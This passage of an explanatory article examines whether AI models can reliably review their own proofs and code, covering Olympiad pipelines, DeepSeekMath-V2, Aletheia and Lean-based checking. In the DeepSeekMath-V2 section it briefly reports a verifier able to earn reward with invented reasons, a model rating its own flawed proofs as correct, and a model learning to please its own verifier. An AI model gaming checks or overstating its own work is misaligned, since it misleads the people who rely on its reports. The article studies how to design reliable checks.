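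A reviewer that accepts every step would already match the author's rate, because it would be right about every correct step. Let p be the share of steps that are correct, t the share of correct steps the reviewer accepts, and u the share of wrong steps it rejects. The share it judges correctly is

pt + (1 − p)u

This is higher than p only if the reviewer rejects more wrong steps than correct ones ((1 − p)u > p(1 − t)). So the result shows that the models could detect some of their own errors.

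A reviewer's accuracy can exceed the share of steps that are correct even if the reviewer misses most of the wrong ones. GPT-4.1, which wrote none of the proofs, rejected only 14% of the wrong steps in the full set but accepted 98% of the correct ones. It therefore judged 63% of the steps correctly, while 58% of the steps were correct.

The grading rules also widen the gap. Annotators counted a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier error. Suppose a proof has ten steps, the fourth is wrong, and all the later ones depend on it. The author gets three of the ten steps right, while a reviewer that notices the one error and follows its consequences judges all ten correctly.

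Results for whole proofs are closer to what a team needs. Across all three models' proofs, GPT-5 objected to at least one step in 94% of the faulty proofs and 14% of the correct ones. When asked for the first wrong step, it identified that step correctly in only 63% of the faulty proofs. It may therefore reject a faulty proof without identifying the error that the author has to fix.

The study also compared how well models caught their own errors and other models' errors. Gemini and GPT-5 both caught the smallest share of errors in Gemini's proofs. Some of Gemini's errors may be hard for any reviewer to notice, so its low rate on its own proofs isn't clear evidence of a blind spot.

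### Systems that write and check

Huang and Yang built a pipeline in which one model solves Olympiad problems and checks the solutions. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to do both jobs. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent for research problems. All three systems write and check proofs in ordinary language.

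| System | What the checker saw | Model used for checking | How often it ran | Closest test of its contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad pipeline | Problem and solution | The author model, with no extra training | Every round, with five passes required for acceptance | Whole pipeline against the best of 32 solutions |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Problem, proof and grading rules | The author model, after training to grade proofs | 64 times per proof | Scores after more rounds of revision, graded by its own verifier |
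| Aletheia | Proposed solution, separated from the author's thinking | The same Gemini base model as the author | Until it approved a solution or reached a preset limit | Whole system against another system on the same base model |

In the Olympiad pipeline, the model writes a solution and improves it once. The checker then lists errors and gaps but is told not to fix them. An optional review removes mistaken objections, and the model revises the solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5 each solved five of the six 2025 Olympiad problems using this procedure and no tools. In an independent evaluation by MathArena, the same models scored only 21% to 38% when they wrote 32 solutions and chose the best one themselves.

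That comparison can't show how much the checker contributed, because the pipeline also added a round of improvement and repeated revisions, and the researchers could run it several times per problem. The baseline already included some same-model review, since each model judged its own 32 solutions. MathArena later ran the pipeline on a university competition, where it scored 94.5% against 57.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, but this also tested the whole procedure. Huang and Yang have no measurements of the checker itself, but their impression is that it seldom misses a serious error and sometimes objects to steps that a mathematician would accept.

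Requiring a proof to pass five checks works well against errors that the checker misses only occasionally. If the checks are independent, an error that the checker misses 30% of the time survives all five 0.24% of the time, while one it misses 95% of the time survives 77% of the time. The rule also rejects more correct work, because a checker that wrongly rejects a sound proof 10% of the time will pass it five times in a row only 59% of the time.

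Shao and colleagues found that an untrained checker wasn't good enough. When their model wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separately trained verifier easily found flaws. They trained the verifier on proofs that experts had scored 0, 0.5 or 1. They also trained a second checker to confirm that the verifier's objections were real, because the verifier could otherwise earn full reward by giving a faulty proof the right score for an invented reason.

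They then trained the author model to assess its own proofs. Apart from a condition on format, the reward was

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of the self-assigned score × quality of the analysis

Suppose the model writes a worthless proof. It earns a reward of 0.24 if it scores the proof 0 and explains the flaw well, and nothing if it claims the proof is perfect. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. The model therefore earns more by admitting an error than by hiding it, though it earns the most by solving the problem.

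In the final system, one model wrote 64 proofs per problem and checked each 64 times, then revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds. It solved five of the six 2025 Olympiad problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. Experts graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the model's verdict. The evidence that the checking step helped is weaker. In a separate experiment, scores rose as the model made more rounds of self-checked revisions, but the team's own verifier gave those scores, and the author model had learned to get high scores from that verifier. The experiment also didn't test revision without checking for comparison.

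DeepSeekMath-V2 is therefore a same-model reviewer whose training included outside help from experts, although automated labels replaced the experts' judgments in the last two rounds. An ordinary fresh instance reviewing a company's code may have had no comparable training for that task.

The Aletheia project offers a reason to hide the author's reasoning from the reviewer. When Feng and colleagues separated a model's final output from its thinking and added suitable prompts, the model noticed flaws it had first overlooked. They suggest that a long chain of thought may lend misleading support to a wrong solution, or that training rewards models for guessing. They do not report the effect of the separation alone, so the prompts may explain some or all of the improvement.

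Aletheia scored 93% on 30 Olympiad-level problems without tools. It beat Google's Deep Think system, which uses the same base model, even when Deep Think used more computation. Aletheia returned solutions to 29 of the problems and was right on 96% of those. On a set of PhD-level exercises, it returned solutions to fewer than 60%, and more than 82% of those solutions were correct. The comparison with Deep Think covers the generator, checker and reviser together and doesn't include the accuracy of unchecked first drafts, so it doesn't show how much the checker improved accuracy.

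### Evidence from outside the model

In these systems the checker still gives an opinion, but a reviewer that can run code can do more than that. If a fresh instance objects that the business-day function mishandles weekend holidays, and the author model replies that the code is correct, asking another instance would only add a third opinion.

The reviewer can instead run the function from Monday, June 29 to Friday, July 10, 2026, first with no holidays and then with Saturday, July 4 listed as a holiday. The function returns 10 and then 9, but both results should be the same because the specification already excludes Saturdays. The employee can settle the dispute by repeating both runs, without having to trust the reviewer.

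The choice of test matters even for this fault. The company doesn't count the first day, so the answer it wants for these dates is 9. In the second run, the function's two faults cancel out and it returns 9, so a test that checked only that result would pass. Comparing the two runs exposes the holiday fault whichever way the reviewer reads "between".

The reviewer's blind spots also affect which inputs it tries. If it assumes, like the author, that holiday lists contain only weekdays, it will never put a Saturday on the list, and every run may seem to confirm that the code works. If the reviewer relies on tests alone and has probability q(x) of choosing an input that exposes error x, it will miss the error with probability at least 1 − q(x), even though it runs the code.

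Generating test inputs automatically can help. If a program runs the function over a whole year and picks ten days at random as holidays, at least one will fall on a weekend about 97% of the time. A team would still need a rule for recognizing a wrong result, such as that weekend holidays must not change the total, and would still need the company to define "between."

Proof checkers provide similar evidence in mathematics. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that software can check. In *Ax-Prover* (Breen, Del Tredici and colleagues, 2026), one language-model agent writes a Lean proof and another checks it by running Lean's compiler. The second agent relies on the compiler's output, and accepts the proof only if there are no errors and the file contains no placeholders for missing steps. The second agent is still useful because the first sometimes stops early or reaches its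 step limit. In one case, formalizing a published cryptography result revealed a subtle gap in the original argument.

The same method works when different models do the writing. In *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026), Gemini produced a proof and Claude Code turned it into about 10,000 lines of Lean. Lean's kernel, which does the final check, then provided a guarantee that neither model could. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tested models on 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and formally verified every solution. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two within a budget of $300 per problem, and four other models solved none.

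Lean checks whether a proof establishes a formal statement, but not whether the statement expresses what people meant. Suppose the author model translated the business-day specification into Lean as counting both the start and end dates. The model would have to fix the holiday fault before it could prove the function correct, but the proof would then succeed even though the function still counted two business days from Friday to Monday.

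An external tool also helps only with errors it can expose. Feng and colleagues found that giving their model Python barely reduced its calculation errors, which were already uncommon. Training the model to use web search greatly reduced invented references, but it could still cite a real paper for a result the paper didn't contain, and checking that the paper exists wouldn't catch that error.

### Which conditions have experimental support

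Access to reliable external evidence is the best-supported condition for same-model review to work well. It helped in the self-correction studies that Kamoi and colleagues reviewed and in Jin and Chen's code reviews. Review also seems to work better when answers are easy to verify, though Stav and colleagues found only a correlation across tasks.

The reviewer must also be capable enough to notice errors. Among the 29 reviewers that Pandit and colleagues tested, weaker ones accepted almost everything. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, rejected only 10% of the wrong steps. Models that were better at solving hard problems were generally better reviewers, but the study didn't show that one ability causes the other.

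In a direct comparison, gpt-oss-20b's balanced F1 score rose from 59.7 to 70.9 when it reasoned longer. This score combines the share of correct steps accepted with the share of wrong steps rejected. A majority vote over as many as 16 quick checks made little difference. The Olympiad pipeline and DeepSeekMath-V2 instead require a proof to pass every check, but the benefit of that rule is inferred from their overall results.

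The value of hiding the author's thinking from the checker is also mostly inferred, since none of the published comparisons of these systems changes only that. The same is true of letting the system give up. Aletheia's accuracy on the problems it answered suggests that this helps, but no version of Aletheia had to answer every problem for comparison.

Review by the same model may also work better when the question is clearly worded. Competition problems usually have one intended meaning, while research problems can be less precise. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) applied Gemini to 700 of Erdős's conjectures. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that only 6.5% of 200 graded solutions from this project were "meaningfully correct." According to a passage quoted by InfoQ (2026), Aletheia remained more prone to error than human experts even with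 its verifier, and tended to misinterpret ambiguous questions. The conjectures were also much harder than competition problems, so the low success rate doesn't show how many of the failures came from ambiguity.
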